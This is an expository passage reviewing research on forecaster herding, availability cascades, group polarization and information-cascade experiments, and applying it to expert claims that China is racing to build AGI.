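Advisers can also distort their forecasts without hearing anyone else's. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, studied experts who all announce a number at the same time. Suppose the senator now asks how many months the rival is behind. Public information suggests ten. Sam's own research suggests two and is as reliable as the public information, so his honest forecast is six, halfway between them.

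Suppose the senator expects honest forecasts and infers from each one what the adviser's research found. Sam's best guess at the truth is six, and he wants her to think his research came close to the truth. An honest adviser whose research pointed to six would average that with the public figure of ten and say eight. So Sam says eight, in effect herding towards the public figure.

A senator who understands this can't take the eight at face value, and precise, honest reports become impossible. The adviser can still say something as rough as "closer than people think" or "further than people think". These forecasts aren't biased, but they leave out much of what the adviser knows. Ottaviani and Sørensen note the paradox that wanting to look like good forecasters makes people poor ones. A crude public statement also allowed Carol's colleagues to fall into a cascade, so worries about reputation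 could help to start cascades as well as produce behavior that looks like them.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's other model, many forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever comes closest. Here Sam says about five. He thinks six is the most likely answer, but going slightly lower barely reduces his chance of being right, because his belief is nearly flat around its peak. Most of his rivals are crowded nearer to ten, so he would share the prize with fewer people if he won. When private and public information are equally reliable, each contestant gives his own research a weight of (√5−1)/2, or about 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an honest forecaster and 25 per cent for an adviser who shades towards the public figure.

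A listener who knows that Sam is in a contest can work back from his forecast of five months to the two months his research suggested. Someone who takes the forecast literally will think the rival is closer than the evidence implies. But contests push advisers in both directions. An adviser whose research pointed to eighteen months would say about fifteen, when an honest forecast would be fourteen. With many advisers on each side, the exaggerations largely cancel in the average. A contest for attention could therefore explain a whole profession's drift towards alarm only if the audience also preferred one kind of answer.

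Whether experts copy or exaggerate depends partly on how confident they are in their own talent. Those who are unsure have reason to stay near the prevailing view, while confident experts have reason to depart from it, because able people's honest views tend to be further from the prevailing view and departing from it therefore looks like ability. A prize for first place also encourages bold claims, especially when most competitors are bunched together. In both the reputational model and the contest model, though, experts are honest if there is no public information for them to move towards or away from. In the reputational model, experts also do best by being honest if the audience commits in advance to judging each forecast by the size of its error, and keeps to that.

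### What financial analysts do

Financial analysts are useful for testing these models because they publish forecasts of company earnings, the companies later announce the true figures, and researchers can see which analysts keep their jobs. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced were also more likely to lose their jobs after forecasts far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often.

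Staying close to the consensus is weak evidence by itself that forecasters are protecting their reputations, because a newcomer who knows less than her colleagues has good reason to lean on their forecasts even if she doesn't care about her career. The job losses are harder to explain this way, because the comparison holds accuracy constant. Still, employers may have been punishing weak reasoning behind some bold forecasts, which a measure of accuracy can miss, rather than boldness itself.

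Employers can also reward forecasters for leaning in one direction. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move up to prestigious brokerage houses. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were also more likely to move up. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more when an analyst's own firm was underwriting the shares (helping the company to sell them), and also during the stock market mania of the time. An analyst who responded to these rewards would have leaned towards optimism even without copying anyone.

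Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati (2006), in *Who Herds?*, tested whether analysts herd on average and concluded that they do the opposite. Earlier researchers had often looked for bunched forecasts, but people can act alike simply because they received the same information, as Devenow and Welch (1996) pointed out about investors who buy the same stocks. Bernhardt and his colleagues therefore compared each forecast with both the consensus and the eventual result.

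Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn $1.00 a share, and an analyst forecasts $1.10. If that is her honest middle estimate, actual earnings should be above it about half the time and below it about half the time. If she really expected $1.20 but moved her forecast towards the consensus, actual earnings will usually be above $1.10. If she expected $1.05 and exaggerated her difference from the consensus, they will usually be below $1.10. The researchers combined forecasts above and below the consensus to cancel out general optimism or pessimism. They found that analysts who departed from the consensus went too far in that direction more than half the time.

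Ottaviani and Sørensen take such findings as support for their contest model. But analysts who honestly overrated their own research would also overshoot, so the test shows that forecasts are too far from the consensus, not why. Ottaviani and Sørensen also mention an older objection by Michael Keane and David Runkle. An unexpected recession makes every analyst wrong at once, so a thousand errors may amount to far fewer independent observations, and an apparent bias may be due to chance. Later studies, including that of Bernhardt and his colleagues, used methods designed to allow for common shocks.

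The two results are compatible because Hong and his colleagues compared junior analysts with senior ones, while Bernhardt and his colleagues measured how analysts behave overall. Junior analysts could be more cautious than senior ones in a profession that exaggerates on average. Clement and Tse (2005) likewise found in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* that analysts with more experience, a better record or a larger employer were more often bold. Bold forecasts were also more accurate, probably because people with good information are more willing to depart from the consensus, so the finding gives a poorly informed analyst no reason to be bold.

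Correctly predicting one extreme event is poor evidence that a forecaster is well informed. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) used two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters, and found that people who correctly predict extreme events tend to be worse forecasters overall. For example, someone who predicts a revolution every year will eventually be right, but will be wrong in all the other years. Using the same newspaper's panel, Mitchell and Pearce found signs in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* that independent forecasters make more radical predictions than those employed by financial institutions. Independent forecasters may need the publicity more, but people with unusual opinions may also prefer to work for themselves.

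### How alarm can feed on itself

Experts' audiences also talk to one another, and an availability cascade can start among them. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein traced such cascades to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Kuran and Sunstein described two motives for joining in when others voice worry about a danger. One is informational, because people who know little about the danger reasonably suppose that others wouldn't be so worried without a reason. The other is reputational, because people can win approval or avoid condemnation by voicing a worry or keeping quiet about their doubts. Either motive adds to the talk about the danger, which makes it easier for the next person to picture and so makes it seem more likely. Some activists and others, who may be entirely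 sincere, try to start this process by publicizing vivid cases to further an agenda. Kuran and Sunstein called them availability entrepreneurs.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Alar, a chemical that apple growers sprayed on their trees to keep the fruit from dropping early. In February 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* warned that Alar put children at risk of cancer, based on a report by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had hired a public relations firm to plan the publicity. Schools took apples off their menus, sales fell sharply, and within months the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for use on food in the United States. Parents who had never heard of Alar had reason to think the schools knew something, and a grocer who said the risk was tiny could seem not to care about children. Kuran and Sunstein thought the reaction was far out of proportion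 to the danger.

The journalist Elliott Negin, however, argued in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 1996 that the Alar scare was justified. Before the broadcast, the Environmental Protection Agency had already classed Alar as a probable human carcinogen and was moving to ban it. An availability cascade may explain why the public reacted so fast in 1989, but whether people overreacted depends on how dangerous Alar was, which the theory doesn't cover. People risk using the term only for alarms they already consider foolish.

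In *Fear of Democracy*, Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues (2006) objected more broadly to Sunstein's work on risk. They argued that people judge dangers partly by their values, and that this explains why groups who hear the same public debate remain divided over guns or nuclear power. If so, a cascade may spread among people who share an outlook without reaching those who don't. How often a claim appears in the press would then be weak evidence of who believes it.

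### Applying this to claims about China

Applying these models to AI strategy is an inference from theory and from other professions. The biggest difference is that judgments about AI strategy are harder to check. Earnings forecasts can be checked every quarter, when companies report their results, but it may never become known whether the Politburo intended to reach AGI first, and by the time it does, the advisers who gave opinions on it may have retired. In the meantime, audiences are likely to judge experts by what they can see, such as their fluency, their contacts, and whether respected people agree with them.

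Models differ on what experts do when nobody checks their answers. Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss a model by Adam Brandenburger and Ben Polak in which observers judge a decision before the truth is known, and people move towards received opinion. They also discuss one by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which observers never see the truth, and people exaggerate to look talented. In another of Prendergast's models, subordinates lean towards what they think the boss believes. A staff member could be in that position when briefing an official who is convinced that China is racing, or one who thinks the race is a myth.

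The rewards probably differ by audience. At a defence conference, an expert who doubts the strong race claim may look naive, and a think tank may get a hearing more easily for a proposal that mentions China. Among scholars who regard the race as an American invention, an expert who takes the strong claim seriously may look ignorant of China. Podcast audiences may reward whichever view is more startling. The same expert could copy others on one question and exaggerate on another, for example by agreeing with everyone that China is racing but naming the earliest date for its success in order to stand out.

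Each of these possibilities would produce different evidence. If advisers are protecting their careers, junior advisers should depart from their colleagues' view less than equally well-informed senior ones do, and should express more doubt in private than in public. If advisers are competing for attention, their public forecasts should err by being too far from the consensus, among both sceptics and believers. If employers reward alarm, we would expect them to promote alarmed advisers more often than equally accurate calm ones. The last two checks require forecasts that can be compared with outcomes, such as whether a Chinese company will release a model that matches the best American one by a given date.

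Research on economic forecasters gives some reason for caution about using anonymous surveys to find experts' private doubts. Keane and Runkle trusted the figures that forecasters gave to surveys because the forecasters sold the same figures to clients. If so, any slant meant for the clients ends up in the survey too. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a 1997 analysis by Tom Stark which found that forecasters in an anonymous survey faced much the same incentives as those who signed their names. An expert who has said on ten podcasts that China is racing will probably give the same answer anonymously, and she may well have come to believe it by then.

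## Experiments on discussion among like-minded people

Conversation can change what people privately believe as well as what they are willing to say. To test for group polarization, psychologists ask people for their opinions, let them talk in small groups, and ask again. Whether a shift in opinion is a mistake depends on what the members told one another.

### From a shift towards risk to polarization

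In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, asked management students to advise imaginary people who faced a risky choice. One was Mr A, a married engineer with a child, who could leave a secure job for one at a new company that might fail. Each student chose the lowest chance of the company's success, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, at which he would tell Mr A to take the new job. The students then discussed the cases in groups and agreed on answers. The groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted on average when alone. This surprised psychologists, who had expected groups to pull people towards the middle. Later researchers found that members' private answers shifted too, even when the researchers waited two to six weeks after the discussion to ask for them.

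Psychologists called this the risky shift, but the name was too narrow. On some dilemmas, such as whether a couple who quarrel should marry, groups became more cautious than their members had been. In general, groups moved further towards whichever side their members had favoured at the start.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed in 1969 that group discussion also makes attitudes more extreme when no risk is involved. They studied about 140 male secondary-school students, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*. At first, the students mildly approved of President de Gaulle and mildly disapproved of Americans. They rated statements on both subjects alone, then in groups that had to agree on a rating, then alone again. After the discussions they thought better of de Gaulle and worse of Americans, and their final private ratings still showed both changes.

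In 1970 David Myers and George Bishop grouped high-school students by how racially prejudiced they were, so that each student talked about race with others of similar views. They didn't ask the groups to agree on anything. The more prejudiced and less prejudiced students were 4.0 points apart before the discussion, on a scale from −9 to +9, and 6.4 points apart after it. Students who answered the questions twice without a discussion did not shift.

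*Group-Induced Extremization* (Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, 1973) collects these results and others, including Willem Doise's study, in which students rated their own school, and a study by Colin Fraser and colleagues that used dilemmas like Stoner's. The last column of the table below gives each shift as a share of the whole scale.

| Study | What people rated | Scale | Before | After | Shift |
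|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni | De Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 5% |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni | Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | 8% |
| Doise | Their own school | −3 to +3 | −0.34 | −0.60 | 4% |
| Myers and Bishop | Race relations (more prejudiced students) | −9 to +9 | −1.10 | −3.01 | 11% |
| Myers and Bishop | Race relations (less prejudiced students) | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 | 3% |
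| Fraser and colleagues | Dilemmas where most favoured risk | 1 to 7 | 2.42 | 1.67 | 13% |
| Fraser and colleagues | Dilemmas where most favoured caution | 1 to 7 | 5.27 | 5.45 | 3% |

These shifts are modest, and the last is too small to distinguish from chance. But the shifts went the same way in study after study, on very different subjects. In 1976 Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed the research and concluded that discussion generally strengthens whatever tendency a group's members had on average beforehand. The topics of the papers from those years that Myers lists in *Group Influence* include militarism, illegal behaviour and simulated juries.

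### When only the dissenter moves

A group's average can become more extreme even if none of its members does. Lamm and two co-authors give an example on a scale from −5 to +5. Four people start at +5, +2, +1 and −2, an average of +1.5. After the discussion, the person at −2 moves to 0 and the others don't move. The average is now +2, so the group looks more extreme. But the only person who moved became more moderate, and the members' average distance from neutral fell from 2.5 points to 2.

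The three psychologists thought that much of the evidence up to 1973 showed a minority giving way to the majority. They made an exception for a 1971 experiment by Myers and Bishop, who used only questions on which people already leaned clearly to one side. In that experiment, individual members became more extreme on average.

A workshop of AI strategy experts might begin with nine believers in the strong race claim and one doubter, and end with ten believers. The doubter may have heard a good argument or just grown tired of arguing, and the nine may be no surer than when they arrived. An outsider who sees only the workshop's joint statement can't distinguish this from a case in which all ten became more convinced, so researchers need each person's private view from before and after the workshop.

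### New arguments, or comparison with others

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people shift. The first is that they hear new arguments, most of them for the view they already held. In Myers and Bishop's 1971 experiment, 76 per cent of the arguments favoured the side that most people already preferred, and groups tended to shift more when that share was higher.

The second explanation is that people compare themselves with others, which can shift their views even if nobody gives a reason. Many people like to think they are a little ahead of the average in a direction their group admires. Someone who considers herself tougher on China than most of her colleagues may find at a conference that half the room is tougher than she is. To stay ahead, she has to take a tougher position, and so do others who notice the same thing.

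Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur defended the first explanation in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), claiming that arguments alone could explain the shifts. They were answering Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought that comparison gave people the motive to shift and that arguments made shifting easier.

Evenly split groups offer a way to test the two explanations. If people compare themselves mainly with their own side, the two sides should move further apart. If they respond to arguments, the sides should move closer together, because each side hears more new arguments from its opponents than from its own members. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978), Vinokur and Burnstein reported two such experiments with 455 undergraduates. The sides moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared, but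 it was small by comparison.

Daniel Isenberg settled much of the dispute in 1986 with a review of 21 articles covering 33 tests. He concluded that both mechanisms operate, usually together, and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. Comparison seems to matter more for questions of taste or values, when members want harmony, and when they answer in public, while arguments matter more when members want a correct answer and give it in private. Whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI first is a factual question, which favours arguments, but experts often discuss it in public and among people whose approval they need.

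The presence of a rival group can strengthen polarization. In 1990 Michael Hogg, John Turner and Barbara Davidson found that groups became more cautious when they faced a rival group that favoured risk, and riskier when they faced a cautious one. They suggested that people conform to an idea of their own group that sets it apart from the other. Doise found something similar in 1969, when students judged their school more extremely if they also had to guess what students at a rival school thought of it. His result was only borderline, and the difference disappeared when the students later answered alone. Still, people who believe in an AI race with China and those who doubt it might be open to the same influence if they define themselves against each other.

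Repeating a view can also make people hold it more extremely. Brauer and Judd (1995) found this effect in group discussions, and found that it was stronger when members reused one another's arguments. This is the clearest case of opinions becoming more extreme without new evidence, because people learn nothing about the world by repeating themselves. An expert who gives the same talk at six conferences may become more extreme in the same way.

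### Five people and ten arguments

If polarization comes from hearing new arguments, it isn't clear that it is a mistake, since people are supposed to change their minds when they hear good arguments. Suppose five analysts discuss the strong race claim. Each knows two arguments for it that none of the others know, and all five know the same argument against it. Each analyst therefore starts with two arguments for the claim and one against. After they share everything they know, each has ten for and one against.

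Suppose each argument for the claim doubles the odds that it is true and the argument against halves them. Suppose also that without these arguments the analysts would give the claim a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Each then starts the meeting at 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. Once all eleven arguments have been shared, the odds are 128 to 1, or just over 99 per cent. Every analyst leaves the meeting far more convinced than any of them was before it, and their confidence is justified if the arguments are separate and fairly gathered.

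People can be right to shift even if they share only their conclusions and no arguments. If five people start from even odds, look into a question independently and each become 60 per cent confident that the answer is yes, their combined evidence justifies 88 per cent confidence. The finding that a group became more extreme therefore isn't enough to show that its members made a mistake.

The analysts' 99 per cent could be badly wrong in two ways. First, their ten arguments might not be separate. Five might be different readings of one speech by a Chinese leader, and the other five different readings of one budget. Then there would be only two pieces of evidence for the claim and one against, and the analysts should still be at 33 per cent. This is the double counting that DeMarzo and his colleagues modelled, except that here the repeated evidence looks new each time.

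Or the arguments might be separate but an unrepresentative sample. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, but nine of those against the claim have appeared only in Chinese, which none of the five analysts can read. All twenty together would cancel out and leave the odds at their starting point of 1 to 4. The analysts are 99 per cent confident when the full evidence supports 20 per cent, though nobody has reasoned badly or hidden anything. Five sceptics who had all read the same critics of the race narrative could end up just as wrong in the other direction.

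Overlap among the arguments gives the analysts a clue to how good their sample is. Their ten arguments for the claim didn't overlap, while all five people came up with the same argument against it. If they had searched independently and equally hard on both sides, this would suggest that arguments for the claim are plentiful and arguments against it are scarce. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, from how often they catch the same fish twice. But if all five people took the objection from one well-known article, the overlap shows only that the article is popular.

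Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. The juries awarded systematically more money than their median juror had favoured before the discussion. The researchers attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that people arguing for a higher award have an advantage. It may similarly be easier to argue for taking a security threat more seriously than less seriously, but this is a guess based on a different setting.

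### What everyone knows crowds out what one person knows

The five analysts in the example tell one another everything, which real groups don't do. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had the most good qualities. When every student had all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose A. In other groups, the researchers gave every student some of the information and divided the rest among them, so that each knew only some of A's strengths. The members of each group still had all the information between them, but only 18 per cent of these groups chose A.

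Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because people can see the best option only when they combine what they know. Groups usually fail to combine it because they spend their time on what everyone already knows. In a 2012 review of 65 studies, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups mentioned far more of the shared information than of the information only one member had. Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had all the information.

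Part of the reason is that an argument has more chances to come up when more people know it. If each of the five analysts has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given argument he knows, an argument known to only one of them comes up 30 per cent of the time, while an argument known to all of them comes up 83 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, each analyst would leave with his own two arguments for the claim and, on average, 2.4 of his colleagues' eight. He would then have about 4.4 arguments for and one against, instead of the ten for and one against that full sharing would give him. Poor sharing would therefore make the group less extreme than its evidence warranted.

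More often, though, poor sharing of information probably helps the majority. Suppose all five analysts know the familiar arguments that China is racing, and only one has read a provincial budget that suggests otherwise. They will spend most of the meeting on the familiar arguments, and the budget has only a 30 per cent chance of being mentioned. Even if it is, nobody else can confirm it, while any of the five can confirm the familiar arguments. The analyst who read the budget may leave thinking that her colleagues considered it and weren't impressed.

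### Colorado, and students who forgot where they started

The best-known experiment on political talk among like-minded people, reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), brought together 63 Colorado citizens from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. To make sure that people fitted their city's reputation, the researchers asked them about Vice President Dick Cheney and sent home Boulder residents who liked him and Colorado Springs residents who didn't.

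The rest formed ten groups, usually of about six people, with everyone in a group coming from the same city. They discussed whether the United States should join a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action (giving some preference to disadvantaged groups), and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Everyone first gave their views privately. Each group then discussed each question for about fifteen minutes and tried to agree, and afterwards the members answered privately again.

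The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three questions, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Many people in Colorado Springs were close to neutral on the climate treaty before the discussion and firmly opposed it afterward. Discussion widened the gap between the two cities and reduced disagreement within each group. People gave their final answers privately, so they weren't just going along with the group in public.

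The experiment had only ten groups, and their members were trying to reach agreement, which encourages dissenters to give way. The researchers also could not tell which city had moved closer to the truth, because two of the three questions depend largely on values. On the third question, about the treaty, people in Colorado Springs may have heard good economic objections for the first time.

People often don't notice that their views have shifted. In *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion*, Keating, Van Boven and Judd (2016) had like-minded students talk for fifteen minutes about American presidents and candidates. The students then gave their current views and tried to recall the views they had given before the discussion. According to CU Boulder's *Like-minded discourse breeds extremism* (2016), about 80 students compared Barack Obama with George W. Bush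 in the first experiment. About 350 took part in the second, on Obama and Mitt Romney, which included a comparison group that had no discussion.

In both experiments the students became more extreme and remembered their earlier views as more extreme than they had been. In the first, they thought they hadn't changed at all. In the second, they noticed some change but underestimated it by more than the students who had no discussion did. The students' new opinions predicted how they remembered their old ones, even after the researchers controlled for their actual earlier opinions. They seem to have inferred their earlier opinions from their new ones.

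Conservatives shifted more than liberals in both experiments. Keating pointed out that Romney's supporters had started out more moderate and so had more room to move, but said the researchers didn't know the reason for the difference.

AI strategy experts' memories are therefore poor evidence of whether discussion has shaped their views. An adviser who says she thought China was racing long before she started going to conferences may be sincere but wrong. A sceptic who says he never believed it could be wrong in the same way. Their old emails or published forecasts would be better evidence.

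### Groups that did not polarize

The strongest evidence against a general law of polarization comes from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses public policy. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) analysed 21 of these polls, held in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere. The organizers send everyone a balanced briefing beforehand and assign people to small groups at random. Moderators guide the discussions lightly, and panels of experts answer questions. The groups don't vote or try to agree, and participants record their views confidentially before and after.

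The researchers looked at 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue, scoring views from 0 to 1. In 45 per cent of cases, the group's average moved towards the end of the scale it was already nearer. On average, groups moved 0.022 towards the middle, about as much as if five people in a group of twenty had each moved 0.1 in that direction.

People did change their minds. Group averages moved by about 9 per cent of the scale in one direction or the other, as far as many groups moved in the early experiments, but they didn't consistently move towards more extreme positions. James Fishkin, who co-wrote the study, invented the deliberative poll and has an interest in its success, but the sample is large and the data are public.

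The result is easy to reconcile with the Colorado experiment. Groups drawn at random usually contain people from both sides, so few were like-minded to begin with. The groups also had briefings, experts and moderators, and didn't have to reach agreement. Luskin and colleagues suspect that several of these features help, but since all the polls share them, the data can't show which matter most.

In 2015 the Finnish researchers Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä reported that like-minded groups discussing immigration did not generally polarize when they had balanced information and a moderator. In 2019 Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund compared like-minded groups that talked freely with ones that had a moderator and rules for fair discussion. Only the groups that talked freely became more extreme. These results suggest that an institution whose staff mostly agree could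 reduce polarization without hiring its critics, though hiring some would probably help too.

Research in the 2020s has also supported the original effect. Sara Hobolt, Katharina Lawall and James Tilley ran a large experiment in Britain, published in the *American Political Science Review*, and registered their predictions in advance. They assigned party supporters to discuss a policy either with their own side or in mixed groups. Those who talked only with their own side ended up more polarized, both in their views on the policy and in their feelings about the other side. Because the comparison was with mixed groups, some of the difference may have come from mixed groups becoming more moderate, though that hardly matters to an organisation deciding whom to invite to a workshop.

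The evidence for group polarization therefore seems reasonably strong for like-minded people who talk freely, and much weaker for discussion in general. Among AI strategy experts, a private dinner for people who signed the same open letter resembles the Colorado groups. A Track II dialogue between American and Chinese specialists, with a chair and papers from both sides, is more like a deliberative poll, although its members are not a random sample.

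### From students to strategists

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and most participants had no particular knowledge of the subject. AI strategy experts talk to one another for years, so small shifts could accumulate. But if the shifts come from hearing new arguments, they should shrink over time, because people who have read the same forums for years have few new arguments left to hear. Some researchers have found that established groups polarize less, as do groups discussing problems they know well. Experts might therefore do most of their shifting in their first months in the field, before anyone measures it. If the shifts come from comparison or repetition instead, they could continue even when there are no new arguments to hear.

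Experts also choose which groups they join, whereas experimenters assign people to groups and can therefore separate the effect of discussion from the effect of who is in the group. A think tank that hires people worried about China will have a worried staff even if its employees never speak to each other. Researchers would therefore learn very little about the effect of discussion by comparing its staff with those of a less worried institute. They would have to follow the same people from before they were hired, or persuade a conference to assign its guests to discussion groups at random.

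The biggest gap is that most of these experiments measured attitudes, such as approval of a president, which no later event can prove right or wrong. An older study by Nathan Kogan and Michael Wallach (1966) was closer to the senator's problem, because people estimated the likelihood of events from 0 to 100 per cent. Doise reanalysed their data and found that groups' estimates were more extreme than the average of their members' first answers. But Kogan and Wallach had found that individual members' estimates did not become more extreme, and if anything became slightly less so. Dissenters moving to the majority's side could account for both results. Even this work examined how far people moved rather than whether they became more accurate. Researchers have been able to check accuracy with forecasting teams.

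## Experiments on copying in sequences, networks and online ratings

When a task has a known answer, researchers can check whether people who copy one another get it right, as well as whether they agree. Economists have tested the cascade model this way since the 1990s, and later researchers have run similar tests on shared sources, networks and online votes.

### Six players and two urns

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the cascade model into a game for six players. Urn A holds two light balls and one dark one, and urn B holds one light ball and two dark ones. The experimenter rolls a die where the players can't see it, and uses urn A if it shows three or less and urn B otherwise. In random order, each player draws a ball that only she sees, puts it back, and tells everyone which urn she thinks is in use. The players may not discuss anything else.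 After the sixth guess, the experimenter reveals the urn, pays everyone who was right, and starts again. Veconlab, at the University of Virginia, has a program that runs the game on computers.

Each drawn ball indicates the correct urn two times in three. If the first two players say A, the third is in Carol's position and should say A whatever she draws. If every player reasons this way and follows her own ball when the evidence is evenly balanced, one cascade in five will settle on the wrong urn.

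Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) reanalysed 45 of Anderson and Holt's rounds. In 64 per cent of them a cascade formed and lasted to the final player, and in 27 per cent a cascade formed but a player broke it. A run of identical guesses may only mean that everyone drew the same colour, so the better test of copying is how players guessed when their own ball contradicted the cascade. They followed the cascade nearly three quarters of the time. Some of these cascades were on the wrong urn, so some players had good reason to give the wrong answer even though their own ball favoured the right one.

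### Cascades that break and form again

A line of six is too short to show how long a cascade lasts, so Goeree and his colleagues ran lines of 20 and 40 students. Each student privately drew a ball that indicated the correct urn either five or six times in nine, depending on the experiment. In the simple model, a cascade should last to the end of the line, because no new public information arrives to stop it. All 322 lines produced at least one cascade, but only 25 had one that nobody broke. The lines of 40 with the weaker evidence, five in nine, averaged between seven and eight cascades each, and a typical cascade lasted only about two choices.

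In 84 per cent of cases, the person who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so the break gave everyone behind them new information. When a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6 per cent of the time. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct about 21 per cent of the time and otherwise formed on the same wrong answer. Lines therefore tended to move slowly towards the correct answer.

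Better evidence made cascades much more stable. In a single extra session, Goeree and colleagues used balls that indicated the right answer three times in four, and 28 of 30 lines stayed in an unbroken cascade. If analysts have only weak private evidence about Beijing's aims, these results suggest that opinion would change direction fairly often rather than settle after two endorsements.

Cascades also became less likely to break the longer they lasted. In the simple model, the hundredth endorsement adds no evidence. But if people sometimes dissent when their own evidence contradicts the cascade, each endorsement is weak evidence that the cascade is right. The analysts in the earlier example have signals that are right 70 per cent of the time. If one in four of those with contrary evidence dissents, the chance of an endorsement is 92.5 per cent when the claim is true and 82.5 per cent when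 it is false, so each endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.12. Twenty more endorsements would raise those odds from about 3 to 1 to about 30 to 1, if people continued to dissent at that rate.

This complicates the idea that growing confidence is a sign of double counting. Confidence can reasonably grow with the number of endorsements if people with contrary evidence sometimes speak up. If they are all afraid to, the twenty endorsements provide no evidence. An observer therefore needs to know how free people are to disagree before deciding how much weight to give their agreement.

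### People trust their own evidence too much

Players break cascades largely because they give their own signal too much weight. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments, which had 2,813 participants and 29,923 decisions according to Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*. When players would have done better to follow others, most stuck with their own signal. On average, they gave it up only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, although a player who simply wanted to be right would do so as soon as the odds passed even.

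The bias is probably smaller than Weizsäcker estimated. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that he had estimated the reliability of the signals from the draws that happened to come up, although the players knew the true odds. Using the true odds and a slightly different set of experiments, they found that players followed others 60 per cent of the time when they should have, compared with 44 per cent in Weizsäcker's analysis. The average player switched to following others at odds of about 1.6 to 1. Players earned 87 per cent of what the best choice would have earned them when they should have followed others, and 93 per cent when they should have trusted their own signal.

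Real groups may therefore cascade less than the simple model predicts, because overconfident people's choices still reveal their own evidence. Angela Hung and Charles Plott reported in 2001 that players were more likely to reveal their own signals when they were paid if the group's majority was right, and more likely to conform when they were paid for matching the majority. Professional experience may also help. In 2007 Jonathan Alevy, Michael Haigh and John List ran the game with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, who judged the quality of the public information better than students did.

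But everyone in these games gets a ball, which gives them some evidence of their own. Many people in AI strategy may have none about China, like Thompson's acquaintances who say they aren't experts on the country and then explain what it will do. With no private signal to overrate, they can only repeat what they have heard or stay silent. People in a field where few read Chinese could therefore copy each other more than people in a laboratory group do.

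### Counting one computer's estimate four times

Players in the urn game have to guess why other people chose as they did. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested an easier case, in which participants were told exactly where their information came from. They had to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable estimate. One group of 47 people saw all four estimates. Another 47 saw A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with that of one other computer. Computer A was like a press agency, and the averages were like newspapers that print the agency's story and add some reporting of their own.

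In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. People in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the missing estimates by doubling each average and subtracting A's 12 (for example, 21 − 12 = 9). If they averaged the four numbers they saw, they got 9.88, which gave A's estimate five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The true number was 10, so the mistake happened to bring them closer in that round.

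Most people either corrected fully for the overlap or largely ignored it. The median person who saw overlapping estimates went 68 per cent of the way from the right answer to the answer that ignored the overlap entirely, compared with 5 per cent in the group that saw separate estimates. Everyone who saw overlapping estimates had passed a test that required them to calculate such averages. Enke and Zimmermann found that higher stakes, which nearly doubled average earnings, barely reduced the error, to 65 per cent.

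Simplifying the problem worked much better. When people had only two messages to combine, the error essentially disappeared. It returned in a milder form when the researchers added messages without making the arithmetic harder. In another version, participants worked on both the overlapping and the separate estimates, which drew their attention to the difference. The vast majority then answered correctly, so most people could do the sum but hadn't realized they needed to.

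The senator might therefore do better to ask each of her ten advisers where they got the idea than to ask them to think harder. This is more difficult than the laboratory task because nobody gives her a diagram of who has read what. She also can't count on others to correct the mistake. In another experiment by Enke and Zimmermann, overlapping news distorted prices in a laboratory market, even though traders who accounted for the overlap could have profited from correcting the prices.

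### When exchanging estimates helps

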